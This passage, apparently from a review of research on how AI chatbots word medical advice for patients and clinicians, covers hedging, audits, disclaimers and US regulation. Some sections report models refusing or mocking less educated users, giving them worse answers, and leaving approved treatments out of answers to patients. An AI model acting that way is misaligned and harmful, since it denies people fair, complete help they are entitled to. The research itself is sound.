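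Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses where it happened to match, such as low-confidence answers that included "I am not sure". In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers suggests that developers could train models to give explanations like these. The study used prompts, so it is an open question whether a model trained to write in a lay style would keep such wording.

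In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved calibration but did not make participants' answers more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They also had no other source to consult, whereas a patient who doubts a chatbot can ask a pharmacist.

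"I am not sure" expresses doubt about whether an answer is right. Most medical hedges are about something else, such as the chance that a particular patient will have a side effect. If a model is almost certain that a drug makes 9 in 100 people sleepy, "I am not sure" would be the wrong hedge, and "some people feel sleepy" would be right but vague.

Words such as "rare" and "likely" are vague too, unless the writer and reader share a definition. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, and a "common" one affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. A patient who takes "rare" to mean 1 in 50 overestimates the risk at least twentyfold, and one who takes "common" to mean more than half overestimates it more than fivefold.

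Psychologists have studied how people interpret such phrases in medicine, law and climate policy, and Steyvers and colleagues describe the phrases as imprecise but simple and effective. In their experiment, readers on average ranked the three phrases in the intended order, which supports calling them simple and effective. But an average can hide large differences between readers, and ranking three levels of confidence is much easier than turning them into numbers.

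### Directive wording in answers about diabetes

Firm instructions can also make an answer sound sure. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, had seven physicians in China rate four models' answers to 66 questions adapted from those of patients with type 2 diabetes. Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which tended to give direct, step-by-step instructions, scored highest for practical guidance, with 17.14 out of 20. Its total was 88.36 out of 120, compared with 103.07 for ChatGPT, and the physicians found its accuracy poor where safety mattered most. For example, some of its advice lacked necessary warnings for people with diabetic eye or nerve damage.

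One model is weak evidence that a directive style is associated with inaccuracy. ChatGPT scored 16.52 for practical guidance, only 0.62 points below ERNIE Bot, and had the highest accuracy of the four models, so a model can evidently give clear instructions and be accurate. The risk is that patients can recognize clear steps but can't easily tell whether they are safe.

Chen, Meng and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the impression of authority that polished language can create. This illusion could plausibly explain the trust ratings in the other experiments. The study shows that physicians worry about it, but doesn't show whether it misleads patients, because no patients rated these answers.

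The physicians also complained that some answers were too neutral. One recalled an answer on ketogenic diets that listed advantages and disadvantages but did not clearly warn people with kidney disease against the diet. Another described an answer about constant tiredness that listed many possible causes without suggesting a next step. Such answers could seem careful, but they would not help a patient decide what to do.

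### When people use a chatbot to make a decision

The largest of these experiments tested what people decide after a conversation with a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants chose one of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

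The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
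| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

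Wording can explain only part of the gap. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone, but in 69% when in conversation with users. Much of this drop seems to have come from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. Users added details later in only seven of those. Plainer answers would not have fixed this, but better questions from the model might have.

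The share then fell again, from 69% to under 34.5%, between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Wording may well matter here, because people had been shown a relevant condition and did not name it. But the models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant, so participants had to choose from mostly wrong suggestions. Their final choices were only slightly better, with 39% relevant. An answer that stated which condition was most likely and which was most dangerous might have helped, but the experiment did not vary the wording, so it cannot show by how much.

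Some of the models' advice was wrong in substance and would have been unsafe in any register. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out scenarios rather than experiencing real symptoms, and the models are now old. A current model may ask better questions and give more consistent advice, but developers can't assume this from benchmark scores, which were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models, but these simulated users were a poor substitute. They did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants'. NoteAid-Chatbot's training with a simulated patient may have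 the same weakness.

### Too few hedges and too many

A wrong answer without hedges is dangerous because readers have few other signs that it may be wrong. Shekar and colleagues found that readers placed high trust in doubtful answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by their explanations. Someone who reads "this medicine is safe for you" has no reason to ask whether a kidney problem changes the advice.

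Hedging every answer would not solve this. The phrase "I am not sure" made readers less confident regardless of the model's own confidence, so a model that always used it would make readers doubt its correct warnings as well as its mistakes. A standard disclaimer on every answer has the same flaw. Hedging can also delay care. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, and advice such as "you may wish to consider seeing a doctor" would hardly correct that.

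A sensible compromise is to hedge the diagnosis but give the instruction firmly. For the sudden headache, a lay answer could be "This may turn out not to be serious, but it could be bleeding around the brain. Get emergency help now." The doctor can't be certain of the cause until the patient has a scan, but the patient should get emergency help either way. For a mild symptom, the instruction can be equally firm about when to wait and what change would make it urgent.

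For side effects, a number can replace much of the vagueness. For someone taking 1,000 milligrams of levetiracetam a day, a lay answer could give the trial results on sleepiness this way:

"This medicine may make you sleepy. In trials, this happened to about 9 in 100 people who took it and about 4 in 100 who took a dummy pill."

The sentence keeps the "may" and makes clear that most people on the drug did not report sleepiness and that some would have felt sleepy even without the drug.

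## Audits of what models tell clinicians and patients, and the rules that apply

General-purpose models give clinicians and patients different advice even without fine-tuning for register. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models from eight developers the same mental health cases, each written in three versions, as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. They call the role a user writes from the user's "footing".

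Seventeen of the 19 cases described a condition such as depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or binge-eating disorder. The other two were controls, a recent bereavement and ordinary stress, in which the person probably needed no treatment. Each case ended with one of five questions. One was open ("What would you recommend for this patient?"), and the other four asked about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. The researchers sent each of the 285 prompts (19 × 3 × 5) to every model three times and collected 35,055 answers.

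One of the audited models, GPT-5.6 Luna, then listed every treatment named in the answers and noted whether each answer recommended it. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same cases on a scale from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent).

The audit has no reference answers because experts often disagree about mental health treatment. It can show that the advice changed depending on whether the model was answering a clinician or a patient, but not which advice was better.

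| What the answers contained | To clinicians | To caregivers and patients |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to consult a professional | 66% | 95% |
| A statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified | 6% | 14% |
| A dose, when naming either of two antipsychotics for OCD | 38% | 5% |
| A dose, when naming lisdexamfetamine for binge eating | 29% | 2% |
| A mention of a prescriber, when naming lisdexamfetamine | 24% | 72% |

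Both figures in the first row may be too high, because in a sample of 200 answers, GPT-5.6 Luna found advice to consult a professional in 85% and human coders found it in 74%. The gap between answers to clinicians and answers to patients is probably real, since it appeared in all 41 models, but its size varied a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave this advice in 24% of its answers to clinicians and 95% of those to patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 93% and 94%.

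### Which treatments the models named

The models largely agreed on talking therapies. For example, 98.5% of the relevant answers on borderline personality disorder recommended dialectical behaviour therapy, so the answers given to clinicians and patients could hardly differ on this point. The large differences were in medication.

Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for binge-eating disorder. When the question was open-ended, the models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended it to the clinician all three times and never to the patient. When the question was about medication, the figures were much closer, at 91% for clinicians, 83% for caregivers and 79% for patients.

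Twenty of the models that rated treatments never recommended the drug to patients in answer to the open question. Those 20 gave it an average rating of +2.0 when the case came from a clinician and +2.2 when it came from the patient, so they did not omit it because they rated it as worse for patients.

There is a reasonable case for not mentioning the drug to patients. The models rated it below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries serious risks, and a patient's own account of overeating may not be enough to tell these conditions apart. But patients who never hear that an approved drug exists can't ask a doctor about it. An answer could name the drug and explain that a prescriber must first rule out the conditions that make it dangerous.

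The results for OCD were similar. Across the open and medication questions, the models recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone in 85% and 83% of answers to clinicians, but in 13% to 19% of answers to caregivers and patients. Both are normally added when a first drug has helped only partly, and 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned them included this condition. For anxiety, 539 of the 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that it was not a first choice.

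So lay answers left out doses and, more often, whole treatment options, but when they named a drug, they nearly always kept its main condition. Deep brain stimulation, which involves surgery, is a partial exception. All 169 answers that mentioned it to clinicians reserved it for OCD that had resisted other treatment, but 26 of the 239 that mentioned it to caregivers and patients apparently did not. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed plainer wording such as "if nothing else has worked".

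Lay answers also used more brand names. When the models named sertraline, an antidepressant, they included a brand name in 17% of answers to clinicians and 35% of answers to patients. Patients may recognise "Zoloft" more easily, but favouring brand names also gives one manufacturer free advertising.

### Role, style and diagnosis changed together

The audit can't show that the user's role caused these differences, because the writing style changed along with the role. The clinician's version of the depression case is in clipped notes and begins "Moderate major depressive disorder: low mood, anhedonia". The patient's version begins "Ive been really depressed for like 4 months now". The patient versions generally have misspellings and run-on sentences.

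A third difference is that the clinician versions name the diagnosis in all 17 cases with a condition, while the patient versions name it in seven and the caregiver versions in six. A model given only symptoms has good reason to be more cautious about drugs.

Missing diagnoses probably don't explain the whole gap for lisdexamfetamine, though. The patient's description was the same in the open question and the medication question, and 79% of the answers to the medication question recommended the drug. Most models could evidently connect the description with the treatment once the patient asked about drugs.

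A follow-up study could separate the causes by varying each one independently. Each case would need eight versions to cover two roles, two writing styles, and a diagnosis that is either named or not. These would include realistic situations such as a doctor typing carelessly on a phone or a patient copying a diagnosis from a hospital letter.

### How the wording of a question changes the advice

The style of a patient's message can by itself change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, on cancer patients' questions and posts from a medical forum. For each answer, they recorded whether it recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other resource.

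Models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they asked again without changing the message. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home. The last column covers only cases where doctors' answers showed that the patient needed more care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
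|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The results for dramatic and uncertain language need some caution. Llama 3 8B rewrote those messages and made the dramatic ones 10% to 15% longer, so it may have added or altered details. The last three rows don't have this problem, because a simple program made those changes. All four models are now old, and Gourabathina and colleagues say they wanted to show that answers change, not that any particular change will reliably recur.

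*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, April 2026) found that plain wording had almost no effect on how consistently models answered questions about treatments. The researchers gave eight models these questions together with summaries of the relevant clinical trials. A technical question might ask about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma", and its plain version about "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". Another model judged which way the evidence pointed according to each answer. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two answers agreed 76.1% of the time for technical questions and 75.5% for plain ones.

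Whether the question was phrased positively or negatively did matter. Agreement across all the technical questions fell from 76.2% to 72.0% when one question asked, for example, whether a treatment works and the other whether it doesn't. In longer conversations, where the user kept pressing the point, it fell from 78.4% to 70.7%.

The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Yun and colleagues suggest that supplying the same trial summaries made wording matter less. In a real product, the system would usually use the patient's words to search for documents, so a plain question could bring up different evidence. The plain questions Yun and colleagues used also had none of the typing errors or emotion that Gourabathina and colleagues added. Judging what a trial found is also a different task from deciding whether a particular patient should stay at home.

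The April study compared answers only within each style. It shows that answers to plain questions were as consistent as answers to technical ones. A model that consistently gave one conclusion to technical questions and another to plain ones would still have high agreement rates for both.

The form of a question also matters in the Flathers audit. When the question was about one type of treatment, 136 of the 777 options that the models commonly recommended had an average rating below zero as a first choice, compared with 8 of 239 when the question was open-ended. A patient who asks "Are there any procedures?" is therefore more likely to hear about a poor first choice, though usually with conditions attached.

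### Less educated users

Early evidence suggested that models gave worse answers to people with less education. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. All three models they tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, did significantly worse on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and some refusals mocked the user's speech.

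Those results come from models from 2024, and the questions were not specifically medical. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking about a medicine.

Later tests that changed only the wording found a milder problem. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, wrote many versions of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models almost never avoided a question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. However, the models gave less complete answers, with fewer concrete next steps, when the wording suggested low health literacy.

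Low-literacy wording, which had fewer medical terms and less clear context, had a small effect. It added 0.12 points on a 1-to-5 scale of how much useful content was missing. The choice of model mattered far more, with the worst model, Llama 3.3 70B, scoring 0.79 points higher than the best, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Xu and colleagues treated casual phrasing separately and found that it made no difference to this score. These results suggest that a patient loses more by not knowing the right term than by writing informally, though the clearer questions may simply have asked for more.

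Telling the models to keep the medical content constant and adapt only the language reduced the missing content for four of the five models, with the largest drop for Claude (from 2.32 to 2.14), while DeepSeek got slightly worse. *DischargeSim* (2025), which simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital, also found that most models gave better answers to patients with high health literacy. The gap seemed to be wider for larger models, so it may not disappear as models improve.

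### When the answer doesn't suit the reader

Suppose a model tells a patient on warfarin, "Avoid NSAIDs. APAP prn, monitor INR." This answer is fine for a doctor, who knows that APAP is acetaminophen, "prn" means "as needed" and INR measures clotting. A patient who doesn't know that ibuprofen is an NSAID could still take it after reading this correct warning.

Real answers are usually less extreme, but in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (2024), both doctors and reviewers without medical training found many of ChatGPT's words too technical for patients. The doctors also found some of its sympathy too sentimental for a clinical setting, so lowering the reading grade would fix only part of the problem.

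A suitable tone can also hide a lack of content. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) examined draft replies to cancer patients, including some from Epic, an electronic health records company. Several of Epic's drafts acknowledged the patient's worry and offered reassurance but gave no clear guidance. Patients may find this lack of guidance as hard to notice as the factual errors that increased when researchers trained models to sound warm.

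The opposite mismatch gives a clinician an answer meant for a patient. In the Flathers audit, a clinician asking about OCD might read that "risperidone (0.5-2 mg) has the best evidence", while a lay user might read that "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic". A psychiatrist who got the second answer would notice the missing dose and could look it up. A missing exception is more dangerous because nothing in the answer shows that an exception exists. A doctor outside psychiatry who read only that lisdexamfetamine treats binge eating might not think to check for bipolar disorder.

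The mismatch is probably worse for patients overall. Many use a chatbot because they lack the training and reference books that clinicians can rely on.

### Choosing, asking or inferring the reader

The simplest way to set the register is to give users a switch. Many will never notice it and will keep the default. Others will choose the professional setting because they think it is more complete. They are right if the lay setting leaves out treatments, as many models did in the Flathers audit. Developers can remove this reason for choosing the wrong setting by putting the same options and warnings in both versions.

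A model can also ask who the reader is, but people may give a false answer, and even a true one can mislead. A surgeon asking about their own child's epilepsy medicine is asking as a parent, and may know little about epilepsy. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, readers who called themselves experts on a topic understood summaries of it worse than newcomers did. It would be more useful to ask what the answer is for, such as prescribing a drug or deciding whether to see a doctor. But an extra question is a nuisance, and in an emergency the advice to get help should come first.

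If a chatbot infers from the question whether the user is a clinician, the user does not have to do anything, but may never find out that it guessed wrong. Qiu and colleagues tested 25 models and found that they were poor at identifying the right reading level, as were the models in the ophthalmology study. Even with a much more accurate model, many of the users identified as clinicians would be laypeople, because most people who ask a public chatbot about health are not clinicians. Suppose that 2 in every 100 users are clinicians, and that a program recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of the other users for clinicians. For every 100 users, it would send professional answers to an average of 1.8 clinicians and 4.9 laypeople, so 73% of those answers would go to laypeople.

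Flathers and colleagues add that inferring who the user is can be easy to manipulate and may be unfair. A patient who wants doses can imitate the style of a medical chart, while a nurse who writes English as a second language may get the simplified answer. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has even more to infer from. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung.

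A complete answer in plain language is the safest default, with prescribing detail available to anyone who asks. If the program then misidentifies the reader or the user picks the wrong setting, the answer will be awkward rather than incomplete.

### How current products divide their users

OpenAI separates professionals from consumers partly by product. ChatGPT for Clinicians is for professionals, and Health in ChatGPT is for consumers. OpenAI introduced Health in January 2026 and released it more widely in the US in July. Health switches on when ChatGPT detects a question about the user's own health, so it also relies on inference.

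Pu and colleagues tried Health on 50 patient questions, selecting it manually each time. It switched on for only 42, and the other eight were all about someone else's health, such as a relative's. Caregivers, one of the three user roles in the Flathers audit, may therefore get the ordinary chatbot even when they have chosen Health.

Medical publishers divide readers more loosely. The MSD Manuals, for instance, link their consumer pages to the professional versions, so patients can read both. With Epic's drafting tool, a clinician uses the tool but a patient reads the result, so a model that matched the clinician's language would use the wrong register for the patient.

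Pu and colleagues also found that reading level differs between the ChatGPT app and the programming interface (API). This is a problem for most audits in this field, because researchers usually test models through the API, while consumers use an app. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged a reading grade of 8.0 in the app and 7.4 in Health, compared with 8.9 through the API. With GPT-5.4, the app's answers were harder to read, averaging 11.8 compared with 10.9 through the API. Because the difference changed direction between versions, researchers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

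The medical content of API and app answers differed much less than their style did. This offers some reassurance about the treatment findings in the Flathers audit, which used APIs, but less about disclaimers. GPT-5.4 made statements such as "I can't" or "I cannot" about its own role in 42% of API answers and 25% of app answers.

### Fewer disclaimers, but plenty of referrals

Chatbot answers to medical questions now rarely include a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with this disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

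The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health. Disclaimers on a question about warfarin and ibuprofen could therefore hardly have become rarer.

The decline has not been universal either. In the Flathers audit, 21 of the 41 models used such a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus used one in 91%. xAI's Grok 3 never used one in the study by Sharma and colleagues, while the later Grok 4.6 used one in about 40% of its answers to caregivers and patients. This doesn't prove that xAI changed course, because the two studies used different questions and answers about mental health have always included more disclaimers.

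Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and that advice is still very common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found it in 97% of 908 answers collected from four models in July 2025. A high figure is to be expected, because they used only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen a clinician in person.

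All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases, but three of them usually told people to see a professional even when the human raters thought online advice was enough for the time being. If nearly every answer includes a referral, patients may learn to ignore referrals.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. The adaptation is the useful part, because a fixed sentence lowers readers' trust in right and wrong answers alike, whereas "see a doctor today if the stool is black" tells them what to do. For a model with two registers, it is more important to check that both keep urgent referrals.

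### FDA guidance on decision software

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on January 6, 2026, replacing the 2022 version, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The guidance is not legally binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes, but it shows how the agency interprets the law.

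Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt. Cooley gives the first, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) the other three. In short, the maker must intend the software to:

- leave medical images and signals alone, without acquiring or analysing them
- display, analyse or print medical information
- support or give recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
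- let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

The third criterion distinguishes software for clinicians from software for patients. Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers can't meet it, and CITI Program, a US provider of research training, describes such software as "generally device territory". It is still legal, but the FDA's requirements for medical devices can apply to it. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician.

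None of the criteria mentions vocabulary or tone, so using professional or plain language should not by itself change whether the FDA exempts a product. A chatbot for patients doesn't become exempt by writing like a doctor. A "clinician mode" that anyone can switch on would be weak evidence that the developer intended it only for clinicians.

The fourth criterion is harder to meet for a model trained to sound professional. ProSwitch's answer on levetiracetam gave a detailed but probably wrong reason for its claim about sleep. A doctor can't check a recommendation against an explanation the model made up, however expert it sounds. Links to the drug label or to trials would be a much better basis for review.

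### California's AB 489

California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) addresses whether an AI system gives the impression of being a licensed professional. The governor approved the bill, which added a chapter on AI to the state's Business and Professions Code, on October 11, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

California already banned people from using certain terms, letters or phrases to imply falsely that they hold a healthcare licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis of the July version of the bill, explains that the bill applies these bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality. Because the bill includes functionality, it covers what a chatbot writes as well as how a company markets it. Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare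 Licensing Terms* (2025) describes the aim as protecting consumers from misleading claims in AI-generated health advice, reports and assessments.

According to AGORA's *California AB 489*, a machine-written summary that no editor has yet reviewed, each improper use of a term is a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can seek court orders. If that is right, an improper term repeated in thousands of chatbot conversations could count as thousands of violations.

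A professional register alone probably doesn't break this law either. "Anticoagulant therapy" is a technical term, but it doesn't imply that the writer holds a licence. Putting "Dr" before a chatbot's name or "MD" after it, or having it say "as your physician", would be much riskier.

Fine-tuning could introduce such phrases by accident. ChatDoctor was trained on real conversations between patients and doctors, and doctors naturally write things like "in my practice" or sign with their titles. The model may copy these habits along with their vocabulary. Developers can search the training answers for titles, signatures and claims of clinical experience, and remove them without making the language less professional.
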